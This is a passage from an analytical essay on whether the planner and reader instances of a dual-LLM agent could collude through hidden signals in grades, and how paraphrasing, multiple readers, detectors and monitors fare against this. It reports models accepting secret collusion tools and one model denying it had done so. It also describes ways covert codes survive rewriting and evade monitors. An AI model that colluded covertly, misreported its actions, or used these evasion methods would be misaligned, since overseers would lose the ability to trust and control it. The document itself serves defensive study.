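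Some other agents get feedback nearly as good as in the experiments. A bug-fixing planner can run the project's tests after each attempt, and within minutes they show whether it guessed the location of a fault correctly. The results of Dineen and colleagues are a better guide to an agent like that than to the ordering agent. In the ordering agent, a code more likely comes from what the two instances expect of each other from the start.

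### A different model as the reader

A developer can try to reduce those shared expectations by using a different model as the reader. In the security experiment, five models each played ten games as the sender, always with Sol as the receiver.

| Sender | Developer | Sol's final accuracy | Standard deviation across games | Final updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 98.8% | 2.6 | 100% |
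| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 96.2% | 6.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 36.9% | 38.2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 21.9% | 8.5 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 3.8% | 9.9 | 10% |

Using Terra, a different model from Sol, made almost no difference. Opus's average combines three games that produced a working code with seven that did not. Sonnet scored below chance because blocked updates counted as failures.

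#### Family, capability or willingness

The table suggests that a shared model family is neither sufficient nor necessary for one model to understand another. Luna belongs to the same GPT-5.6 series as Terra, yet Sol learned nothing from Luna's updates, while Opus, from a different family, had three successful games. A shared family could still help, but the experiment cannot show how much because Sol was the receiver throughout. When Dineen and colleagues tried Opus as a receiver in the sentence-choice game, its calls failed on every final test.

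They suggest instead that some models have crossed a capability threshold, which fits Luna. It also fits the sentence-choice game, where Sol read Sonnet's choices well above chance, but Sonnet gave the same guess on every final test when the two swapped roles. Opus fits less well, because a model that lacked the ability would be unlikely to succeed in three games.

Willingness may explain some of the rest, because all five senders were told to keep the finding confidential and some models may follow that instruction more faithfully than others. The two earlier studies of Sol are consistent with this. Sol succeeded in seven of seven games when signalling was allowed and in two of 20 when it was not, although other details also changed. A cleaner test would let Opus and Luna signal openly. Recovery would rise if they had been holding back and stay low if they were unable to signal successfully.

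Sonnet is the most instructive case for a developer choosing a reader. Its 3.8% mostly reflects the monitor, which blocked nine updates in ten. When Sonnet had no monitor and could only choose among ready-made sentences, Sol, a model from a different company, recovered the value between 49% and 65% of the time in three separate sets of games. These higher figures are more relevant to a reader restricted to typed answers, because it also chooses from a fixed set.

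In that pairing, though, clearing the sender's history reduced recovery to chance. Combining another company's model with a fresh start for every query therefore worked in the one case tested. Sonnet might still have habits that this set of four sentences did not reveal.

#### How alike different companies' models are

Using a model from a different company probably reduces shared expectations without removing them. Aharon and colleagues' mixed group of models agreed less than models within a family did, but far more than chance. They also show mathematically that two players who disagree about what stands out can still choose the same option if one option looks unique to both. Models from competing companies are trained on much of the same public text, so such options should be common.

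Another drawback of renting the reader from a second company is that the company receives the whole supplier file. The laboratory can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, if that model is good enough at reading data sheets.

#### Subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning concerns how a model picks up another model's traits by training on its outputs, which is a different matter from whether related models share a private language. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature*. They prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.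 The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

The student in these experiments acquired the preference because training on the numbers changed its weights, not because it decoded a message. A planner's weights do not change when it reads a grade during an ordinary task, so subliminal learning is not evidence that the planner could read a message hidden in the grade.

Subliminal learning's dependence on related models also looks weaker than it first did. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer in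 every condition it tested, including between two small models of different sizes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between different models to internal features specific to each model.

This matters for the laboratory if it ever trains the planner on the reader's answers. The planner could then pick up a preference that no check of the answers would reveal, though using unrelated models would make this less likely. The traits in the experiments were general dispositions, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers. The experiments did not test whether a model could pass on specific information, such as a list of who owns which supplier.

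### Weaker readers and several readers

Luna's result is a reason to use a weaker model as the reader while keeping the planner as capable as the work requires. If the reader cannot build a code, the planner has none to learn. Microsoft's sample code for FIDES already uses a small model as the reader, though for other reasons.

Using a weak reader does not guarantee safety. Sol's success with Sonnet shows that a good receiver can learn from an inconsistent sender, and even a reader with no strategy may have habits that reveal information. Weakness is also relative and temporary, since one year's small models may match the previous year's large ones. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it replaced either model. A reader that misunderstands technical data sheets will give worse grades, while the safety benefit of using one is uncertain.

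Using several readers can limit how much any one of them conveys to the planner. Suppose three readers grade each page independently and the planner sees only the median. Grades of 6, 7 and 8 are all defensible, and the two honest readers give each of them equally often. If the third reader uses its grades to send a message, its choice has no effect when the other two agree, and when they differ it can only move the median within the range of their grades. The most it can convey falls from 1.58 bits per page to about 0.29. Over a hundred pages, that reduces the total from 158 bits to about 29, which is less than the 46 needed for the complete ownership pattern of twenty suppliers.

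This calculation assumes that the other two readers are honest and independent. Three copies of one model would have the same habits, and if all three shifted their grades for the same reason, the median would shift too and carry the full 1.58 bits. Using models from different companies should help, but Aharon and colleagues' results suggest they would still share some habits. Testing the readers on an invented supplier file would show whether the medians still change with ownership.

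Comparing readers can also expose a dishonest one. A one-point difference on a single page means nothing, but if one reader's differences from the others correlate with ownership across hundreds of pages, the pattern is worth investigating. To run this check, the laboratory needs to know the true ownership, which it would for an invented file but perhaps not for one of its own. Running three readers also costs three times as much as running one.

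## Whether the two instances have a reason to collude

A shared code works only if the reader uses it and the planner looks for it, and the fifth premise of the collusion argument is that both would. The planner's possible motive is simple, because the withheld fact may help it do its job. The reader already has the fact and gains nothing directly by passing it on, so its motive is less obvious.

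### What the planner gains from a withheld fact

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, which is the value the agent places on each possible outcome, averaged by how likely the outcomes are. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ when the facts are $s$, and let $e$ be what the agent would find out. Then

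$$\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,u(a,s).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning $e$. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that has learned $e$ can still make the choice it would have made without it, and it switches only if another option now looks better.

Suppose the laboratory already buys a material from supplier A and wants a second source in case A fails. Supplier B is cheaper than supplier C, but B is a poor backup if A and B have the same owner.

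| Order from | Different owners (75% likely) | Same owner (25% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A planner without information about the owners should choose B, for an expected value of 80. A planner with that information will choose B if the owners differ and C if they don't, which gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 = 92.5. The information is therefore worth 12.5 to the planner, even if its only goal is to place good orders for the laboratory.

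A hidden signal in the grades would be less reliable than a plain statement. If it were right 80% of the time, whoever the owner was, the planner could expect 85.5. If it were right less than about 64% of the time, it would be useless, because B would remain the better choice whatever the signal was. A faint pattern becomes useful only once the planner has combined enough grades to act on it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's proof to uncertain evidence of this sort.

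The result depends heavily on the information being free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted claim clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. Wheeler reports Bayesian lore that all apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Such costs are easy to find in the ordering agent. If the laboratory would withdraw a planner it caught decoding grades, and the planner counted withdrawal as a loss of 200, a 6.25% chance of getting caught would cancel the gain of 12.5. For a planner that cares about obeying the laboratory's rules, breaking them is a cost even if nobody notices.

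The proof also assumes that finding out does not change what the options are worth. This fails if a supplier raises its prices after realising that the laboratory knows who owns it. The proof further assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. A planner that mistook random grades for a signal might order from C half the time, and its average would fall from 80 to 75.

### Needing information and having a drive to get it

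Good's theorem describes an ideal agent, but a trained model may request less information than it could use, or more. A planner that requests the name of B's owner while looking for a backup supplier needs that information for its task. It would have a drive to acquire information if it tended to keep seeking information that couldn't improve any of its choices.

The backup example suggests a test. If C were worth only 10, B would be the right choice whoever owned it, so the ownership information would be useless. The laboratory could tell the planner this and penalize every request for information. A planner that requests only what it needs should then stop requesting ownership information. If it continued despite the penalty, and did the same in unrelated tasks, that would be evidence of a drive. A single unnecessary request would not be evidence, because models also make such requests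 by mistake.

*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* gives a reason to doubt that training produces such drives. Evolution kept traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce, whereas machine learning selects parameters and training procedures for how well they perform on tasks. By that argument, training would do little to sustain a drive that didn't improve performance. Still, if looking things up usually improved performance during training, the model could keep the habit in tasks where it doesn't help.

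When the withheld fact is useful to the planner, ordinary competence gives the instances a motive to collude. The premise needs a separate drive only when the fact is useless. The laboratory can sometimes remove the first motive by making a useful fact useless. Suppose the controller has a list of owners and switches the planner's order from B to C if A and B have the same owner. The planner's choice then yields 92.5 whether or not it knows the owners. But this works only for facts that someone has already extracted from the file, and the controller has to hide the switch from the planner.

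### Why shared weights do not give the reader a shared goal

Two copies of a language model can have different goals, even though they share the same weights, because their inputs differ. One can have the goal of placing good orders while the other has the goal of grading a page accurately. Similarly, when a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each copy tries to beat the other because the input assigns one to white and the other to black.

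Let $G$ be the planner's gain from the withheld fact, $w$ the weight that the reader gives to that gain, and $c$ the expected cost to the reader of signalling. The reader has a reason to signal if

$$wG > c.$$

If $w$ is zero, the reader has no such reason, however much the fact would help the planner. The weight could be positive because the reader's instructions describe the whole job and the reader cares how it turns out. It could also be positive because a developer trained both instances on a joint reward, or because the model treats another instance's success as its own.

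When the reader signals only through defensible grades, $c$ can be very low, so even a small $w$ might be enough to motivate collusion. The laboratory therefore gains more by keeping $w$ at zero than by raising $c$. It can ask the reader to grade a page without telling it what the grade is for.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts individually, and he restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Developers would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, so a deceptive answer would survive only if all the relevant systems colluded. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and a dual-LLM agent meets some of both kinds.

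| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | In the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Easier, since two are enough |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Harder, since either instance can refuse |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | Easier if both run the same model, and their objectives are not opposed in any case |
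| Free communication | A few limited channels | Harder, since only prices, dates and grades pass |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little in view | Mixed, since the planner sees many answers and a fresh reader sees one query |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Missing knowledge of the situation | Harder if the reader does not know the planner's task |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to choose conditions that disrupt collusion. For example, applying a fixed model to one problem after another gives stable results and prevents the model from building on earlier exchanges. But much of his argument depends on diverse critics, and a basic dual-LLM agent has none, since its controller checks only the form of an answer.

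#### Copies that choose alike

The usual reply to Drexler is that sufficiently capable systems would not need to communicate to cooperate. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, then cooperate if it expected them to do the same. This is easiest for copies of one model, because each can use its own reasoning as a guide to the other's.

Suppose a model would take part in collusion in 10% of cases. Two instances that decided independently would both take part in only 1% of cases, but two that always decided alike would both take part in 10%. Using one model in both roles can therefore make a rare disposition to collude much more dangerous than it looks when a developer tests one instance at a time.

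The reply is less convincing for a reader and a planner, which have different contexts, than for two copies given the same problem. To coordinate, the reader would have to infer that a planner is looking for the ownership pattern, and the planner would have to infer that a reader is sending one. Even if the reader could predict the planner perfectly, it would have no reason to help unless it cared about the planner's results. Drexler's conditions work mainly by making prediction and coordination harder, which may become less of an obstacle as models improve, whereas separating the instances' goals doesn't depend on their being bad at predicting each other.

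### Experiments on willingness

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and worked together on an attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents seemed to regard one another as peers, so the incident is some evidence that instances can come to work toward a common end. It is weak evidence for hidden signalling, because the agents could write openly on a message board. They didn't have to hide a message in an answer that served another purpose, or find one without being told it was there.

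*Who Else Is In?* (2026) comes closer to hidden signalling. Its agents used clues in public discussion to find partners for collusion, sometimes without explicit instructions to signal, and monitors that could read the full conversation missed many of these exchanges. A planner and a reader don't have to search for a partner, because each has only the other to collude with.

#### Teams with a private channel

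*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would collude if they merely had the opportunity. Teams of agents divided up work such as software tickets, with instructions to maximise the team's joint reward. The researchers then gave two randomly chosen members a private channel, which they presented in the same way as the public one, without suggesting collusion.

A judge model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret $\delta$, the difference between the best reward it could have had, given what the others did, and the reward it got. The pair's advantage was

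$$\bar\delta_{\text{others}} - \bar\delta_{\text{pair}},$$

the amount by which the other members' average regret exceeded the pair's.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment did not show that the pairs acted on their talk. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. When the two agents were told to maximise their own combined reward, the advantage rose in 15.

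One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a reliable gain in 50 paired runs, though Nakamura and colleagues had picked it for the longer test because its first result was high. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. Some of the private talk was harmless. For example, one agent claimed a task and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work.

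The teams mostly consisted of instances of one model, so shared weights alone did not reliably make two members favour each other over the rest. But favouring each other would not have helped them achieve their assigned goal. In the ordering agent, passing on who owns a supplier could improve the orders, so the instances could break the laboratory's rule while pursuing its goal. Dineen and colleagues' games, in which the two sides scored as a team, are closer to the ordering agent's situation.

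#### Games with a secret tool

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents a direct incentive to collude. The agents played four-player games with instructions to maximise their own survival and points. One player was offered either a private channel or secret hints to share with a partner of its choice. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The player could refuse without penalty, and the partner also had to agree.

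Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the words about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. An explicit mention of ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%.

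They also tested four newer models, with 50 offers of each kind:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |

One refusal doesn't show that a model is unwilling to collude. In a dual-LLM agent, nobody would describe a choice between two acceptable grades as unfair, so the neutral offers are the closer comparison. Mentioning an evaluator also changed the results, and Claude Sonnet 5 then refused every offer, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision.

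The experiment is much less informative about the reader's motive. Each player gained points by accepting, whereas a reader that only grades pages gains nothing. The offer also came from the game's designer, so some models may have taken it as permission. When the offer was not attributed to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, though most models that had accepted it still did. Removing the instruction to maximise points reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but the eight open-weight models accepted or refused as before.

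One model's refusal can prevent collusion even when the other model accepts. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of the offers led to an alliance because it almost always chose to partner with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. A laboratory could choose a reader that refuses, provided the refusal holds up under different wordings.

Asking the models afterwards is not a reliable check. In follow-up tests, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret tool when the observer could see only the model's own report. Both OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. The laboratory should therefore rely on the controller's records of what passed between the instances.

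### Joint training without any intention

Training can produce informative answers even if neither instance wants to collude. In the backup example, suppose that 7 and 8 are both defensible grades for B. The reader gives an 8 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ if A and B have different owners and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ if they have the same one, and otherwise a 7. The planner orders from B with probability $b+\eta$ after an 8 and $b-\eta$ after a 7. The average value of an order is then

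$$J = 70 + 10b + 70\,\varepsilon\eta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the grades carry no information about ownership. But a planner would order from B more often after a higher grade, so $\eta$ is probably positive from the start. If the laboratory trains both instances on $J$, increasing $\varepsilon$ then raises the reward, so training pushes the reader to give independent suppliers the higher grade. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the planner gains more reward by responding to the difference in grades. When $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ and $b$ all reach one half, $J$ is 92.5, the same as if the planner knew the owners.

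This can happen without either instance detecting it. The planner might act on the grades without checking them and be unable to identify any owner, even though ownership, which was withheld from it, now affects its orders. To use that information for anything else, it would have to separate ownership from quality in the grades.

Joint training won't always have this result. The planner might learn early to order from B every time, which yields 80. The grades would then have no effect on the reward, so training would put no pressure on the reader. The planner would benefit from using the grades again only if they already indicated ownership correctly more than about 64% of the time, the same threshold as for the hidden signal.

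Zeng and Rudzicz cite research in which pricing algorithms trained by reinforcement learning developed collusive prices in simulated markets without explicit instructions to do so. Prices are visible to every competitor, so this research doesn't show that hidden messages would develop in the same way. The models that learned in training to disguise penalised words are a closer comparison for hidden messages, though they were writing for themselves.

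With joint training, the fifth premise can be weaker, because the instances need no prior disposition to collude as long as informative answers raise the score. The laboratory can avoid this by scoring the reader only on how closely its grades match those of people who do not know the owners. It should choose the reader's prompt and model by the same measure. If it tried twenty pairings and kept the one with the best orders, it could select a pairing that leaks, even without any training.

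## Rewriting and detecting hidden messages

The sixth premise of the collusion argument is that the checks between the two instances do not remove the hidden message. The controller handles every answer before the planner sees it, so it can alter the answer or raise an alarm. For typed answers, it can coarsen or randomise the values. For free text, the usual proposals are to have another model rewrite the text or to run a detector for hidden messages.

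### What paraphrasing removes

In paraphrasing, a third model rewrites a message in different words while keeping its meaning, and the planner reads only the new version. Suppose the laboratory lets the reader add a short comment to each grade, and the reader writes that a product's "certificate is current". The paraphraser might change this to "the certification is up to date". If the reader had chosen "current" to signal something about the supplier's owner, the planner would not see that word.

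Faithful paraphrasing preserves a signal carried by the choice of facts. A supplier file may support a dozen true remarks about a product, and the quarantined model mentions one or two of them. If its choice depends on who owns the supplier, a more faithful paraphraser will preserve that signal more reliably, because replacing a remark about the certificate with one about the packaging would change the meaning.

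Paraphrasing cannot remove a message hidden in a number or a list item. A grade of 7 has no other wording, and neither does "supplier C" when the reader picks it from a fixed list. A paraphraser that turned the 7 into an 8 would be changing the grade. That would be worse than adding random error on purpose, because nobody would know how often it happened or in which direction. Paraphrasing is therefore useless in the strict version of the ordering agent, which passes only prices, dates and grades. It can help in looser designs, where the planner reads summaries or comments.

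### Codes that survive rewriting

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested defences against models that encode information in their own reasoning text. According to *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), paraphrasing substantially restricted what the models could communicate in those tests. Mathew and colleagues later used reinforcement learning on agents whose messages had to get past both a monitor and a paraphraser. Unlike the models in the earlier tests, these agents could adapt to the defences, and neither defence consistently prevented hidden communication.

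Dineen and colleagues first tested rewriting on the ten pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol instances that had already developed a code in their security game. A separate Sol instance, which saw only the public report and the message, rewrote the final updates. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They then started three new games in which the paraphraser rewrote every update from the first round on. The sender remembered its own wording, the receiver saw only the rewritten text, and neither knew about the paraphraser. The researchers matched each game with one that had the same sequence of secrets but no rewriting.

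| Pair | Correct without rewriting | Correct with rewriting from the start | Same rewritten messages, receiver's history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 2 of 16 |
| 2 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 6 of 16 |

Rewriting slowed all three pairs. They were behind their matched games at round 20 but had a working code by round 60. These three games show that a paraphraser can fail, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

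Suppose the sender uses one phrasing for each of four equally likely secrets, and the paraphraser always rewrites a given phrasing in the same way. If the four rewrites are all different, a receiver that has learned them can still identify the secret every time. If two of them are the same, it can be right at most 75% of the time. Rewording alone therefore replaces one code with another, which stops a receiver that knows only the old code, but a receiver that learns from the rewritten text can still decode the secret. To destroy information, the paraphraser has to turn different messages into the same message, or rewrite them so unpredictably that the receiver can't tell them apart.

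A paraphraser added after the instances have worked together for months would therefore look more effective than it is. The laboratory should test it on instances that have had time to adapt to it.

#### Changed facts

The paraphraser also changed the meaning of some updates. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of established messages, it added that somebody was reviewing security logs that the original described only as available or waiting for review. It made the same kind of addition 74 times in the three games that used rewriting throughout. A customer could make a bad decision based on such an error.

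Changed facts also make the fall to 45% harder to interpret, because it could come from damaged content rather than new wording. Dineen and colleagues therefore examined the 28 of 160 cases in which the original had kept to the report and the rewrite stated the same facts. The receiver was right in all 28 before rewriting and in 12 afterwards, so new wording disrupted the code even when the facts stayed the same.

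The same check on the three longer games left only ten of 48 final messages. The receiver got nine of those right with its history and two without it. This suggests that the code did not depend on the paraphraser's factual errors, although earlier errors may have helped the receiver learn it.

#### A paraphraser with the same weights

Sol played all three roles in these games, so the paraphraser had the same weights as the instances whose code it was supposed to disrupt. This could have helped the code survive, because a copy of the sender might rewrite the sender's phrasings consistently or go back to wordings that the receiver would also find natural. But a different model could have consistent habits too, and no game used one, so it is unclear how much the shared weights contributed.

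Dimgba and Williams used a rewriter from a different model family, and it stopped nearly every hidden message in their tests. However, their receiver used a fixed decoding rule and could not learn from the rewritten text, which is a more likely reason for the better result than the rewriter's model family.

A paraphraser that shares weights with the other two instances may also be as willing as they are to let a hidden message through, if copies of a model tend to make the same choices. It can't add anything about the suppliers' owners as long as it never sees the supplier file, but it can leave a suspicious phrase unchanged. The laboratory would do better to use another company's model as a precaution, though this hasn't yet been shown to work.

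### Light and heavy rewriting

A developer could try to solve the problem by rewriting more aggressively. Anwar and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to hide an applicant's nationality in the summary of a loan application, and to recover it from the summary when deciding on the loan. They built six schemes for hiding it, two each based on formatting, wording and meaning. The same model without this training then paraphrased 1,000 summaries per scheme, with either a cautious prompt or one that told it to disrupt every possible hidden signal.

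| Where the signal was | Correct decisions before rewriting | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first scheme | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second scheme | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first scheme | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second scheme | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first scheme | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second scheme | 100% | 100% | 100% |

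Light rewriting fully removed only one of the six signals. Heavy rewriting was much better at removing signals in formatting and wording but had little effect on those in meaning. The receiver's 38% accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, because each decision was either accept or reject, and a receiver that had learned to reverse its guesses would have been right 62% of the time.

Heavy rewriting also damaged 16% of the summaries in a sample of 600, according to a model that compared them with the originals, while light rewriting damaged 3%. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. In another, 12 years in a job became "a decade and a half".

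These errors favored acceptance. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, heavy rewriting lowered accuracy from 67% to 59% for applicants who should have been rejected and raised it from 71% to 74% for those who should have been accepted. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to vaguer language, which weakened the evidence against an applicant. The same effect in the ordering agent would make poor suppliers look better than they are.

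#### Paraphrasing as a test

Some developers use paraphrasing to detect hidden content rather than to block it. Anthropic has tested its own models' reasoning text this way. It collected correct reasoning from a trained model, had another model paraphrase it, and trained two copies of an earlier version of the first model, one on the originals and one on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well, the model probably didn't need hidden content for the task.

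Anwar and colleagues object that the copies would also do equally well if the hidden content had survived the paraphrasing, as it did in most of their schemes under the light prompt. A difference between the copies is ambiguous too, since the paraphraser may have lost ordinary facts. The laboratory would have the same problem if it paraphrased the reader's comments and checked whether the planner's orders got worse. If they didn't, either the comments contained no hidden message, or the message was in the choice of facts.

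### Rewriting only what looks suspicious

Since rewriting damages some honest text, a developer may prefer to rewrite only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested this combination on answers that two 7-billion-parameter models wrote to everyday and technical prompts. They hid short messages in the answers with several fixed codes. One code used synonyms to hide one to four bits per answer, while a much denser code hid one bit in every word or word fragment. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, did the rewriting, and the researchers counted a message as stopped unless the receiver could recover all of it.

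They compared three policies on 104 clean answers and on versions of the same answers with hidden messages:

| | Rewrite everything | Rewrite what a sensitive detector flags | Rewrite what a cautious detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym-coded messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Densely coded messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

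All three columns used the same rewriter. With the cautious setting, the detector missed the synonym code so often that the rewriter was almost never applied to it, so a better rewriter would have made little difference.

The detector was weakest against the code that carried the least information. This is a problem for the laboratory because its secret may be a single bit. An overall score would hide this weakness, since the cautious detector caught half of all the hidden messages, including every message in a third code, which used invisible characters.

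The sensitive setting stops more messages, but its alarms would be weak evidence of collusion. Suppose one comment in a hundred hides a synonym-coded message. Among 1,000 comments, the detector would flag about seven of the ten that hide a message and about 333 of the 990 that don't, so only about 2% of the flagged comments would contain a message. The laboratory could still rewrite every flagged comment, but that would alter a third of the comments that hide nothing, and rewriting every comment might be simpler.

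The experiment has considerable limits. The models were small and a couple of years old, the researchers gave the receiver everything it needed to decode the messages, and the sender could not invent a new code. In a follow-up with 48 answers, a sender that could switch between the two text codes after a failure got 12 messages through in the last round instead of six, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomly varying the rewriting also had no clear benefit.

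Given these limits, the 103 out of 104 result probably overstates how well rewriting would work against instances that can learn, judging by Dineen and colleagues' games. The one out of 104 result depends on this particular detector, and a stronger one might do better. Even with larger models, however, the rewriter still depends on the detector.

### Comparing what two readers can do with a message

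Most detectors look for text that seems unusual, which requires knowing what honest text looks like. Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message enables its readers to do. The receiver and an auditor both attempt the same task, with and without the message, where the auditor is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If $U$ is the success rate, their measure, the steganographic gap, is

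$$\Delta = \left(U_{\text{receiver}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{receiver}}^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(U_{\text{auditor}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{auditor}}^{\text{without}}\right).$$

For the ordering agent, the task would be to guess whether two suppliers share an owner. Suppose the planner is right 60% of the time without the reader's grades and 85% with them, while the auditor goes from 60% to 65%. The planner gains 25 percentage points and the auditor gains 5, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing that gap by the planner's gain gives 0.8, so the auditor can't use four fifths of the planner's gain from the grades.

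In the security game, the sender's updates raised the receiver's accuracy by about 71 points over a standard reply. A Sol instance that had not seen the earlier rounds did only about one point better than guessing with the same updates. The gap was roughly 70 points, even though both readers were the same model.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on cases where they knew what was hidden. In one, they trained models to reason in a private vocabulary. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the auditor had no training in the vocabulary and close to zero when the auditor was the same trained model. Giving an auditor more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because the auditor sometimes worked out the vocabulary.

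In another case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write in cipher, and auditors based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than auditors based on GPT-5. They suggest that related models may share habits that help them decode the text, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. If shared habits are the reason, a model related to the two instances would make a good auditor but a poor paraphraser.

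#### A small gap does not mean a small leak

The gap shows whether a message is hidden from a particular auditor, but a secret can also leak in a message that isn't hidden. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries whose tone reflected the applicant's nationality. The signal could be read without special training, so the trained model and an untrained one both predicted the loan decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, and there was no positive gap.

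For confidentiality, the laboratory therefore needs the first bracket in the formula more than the difference. If the grades help the planner identify owners, the barrier has failed, whether or not an auditor could do the same. The laboratory can then use the difference to judge whether a similar auditor could have caught the leak by reading the grades.

The same distinction applies to a paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues trained to reduce the gap. It nearly eliminated the gap in the private-vocabulary test by making the hidden content readable to the auditor, while the receiver lost almost nothing. This would help a laboratory find a leak, but the paraphrased message would still have to be blocked before it reached the planner.

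The method also requires the laboratory to choose the right task and know the correct answers, which it would for an invented supplier file. A test about delivery times would miss a code about owners. A planner that suspected a test could pretend not to understand the grades, and one that saved the information for a later task would show no gain during the test. Still, this is the only method described here that detects a code without assuming where in the message it sits.

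### What watching the messages cannot establish

A laboratory may not be able to run such tests on its real traffic, where it doesn't know the true owners. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) studied how much a monitor can infer from the messages alone. They generously gave the monitor the exact frequency with which an honest sender would write each message and let it observe the receiver's actions, but they withheld the private record behind each message.

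The ordering agent shows why that missing link matters. Suppose that half of all supplier pairs share an owner, and that 7 and 8 are both defensible grades for a product. An honest reader chooses between them at random. A colluding reader gives an 8 if the owners differ and a 7 if they don't. Both readers give 7s and 8s equally often, so a monitor that counts grades can't distinguish them. It can conclude only that each grade reveals between zero and one bit about ownership. More generally, hidden messages can in theory follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, in which case no detector can find them from the text alone.

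Pandey and colleagues then tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read incident reports and sent short messages to a program that assigned each incident to one of 16 routes. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the routing did not need. They compared an honest sender with two compromised ones.

| Sender | Private fact recovered | Correct routes | Monitor that knows the first compromised sender's method, given 16 messages at a time |
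|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 49.9% | 98.9% | – |
| First compromised sender | 100% | 98.6% | Ranks it as more suspicious than the honest sender 97% of the time |
| Second compromised sender, built to preserve the honest distribution | 97.7% | 98.95% | 54% of the time |

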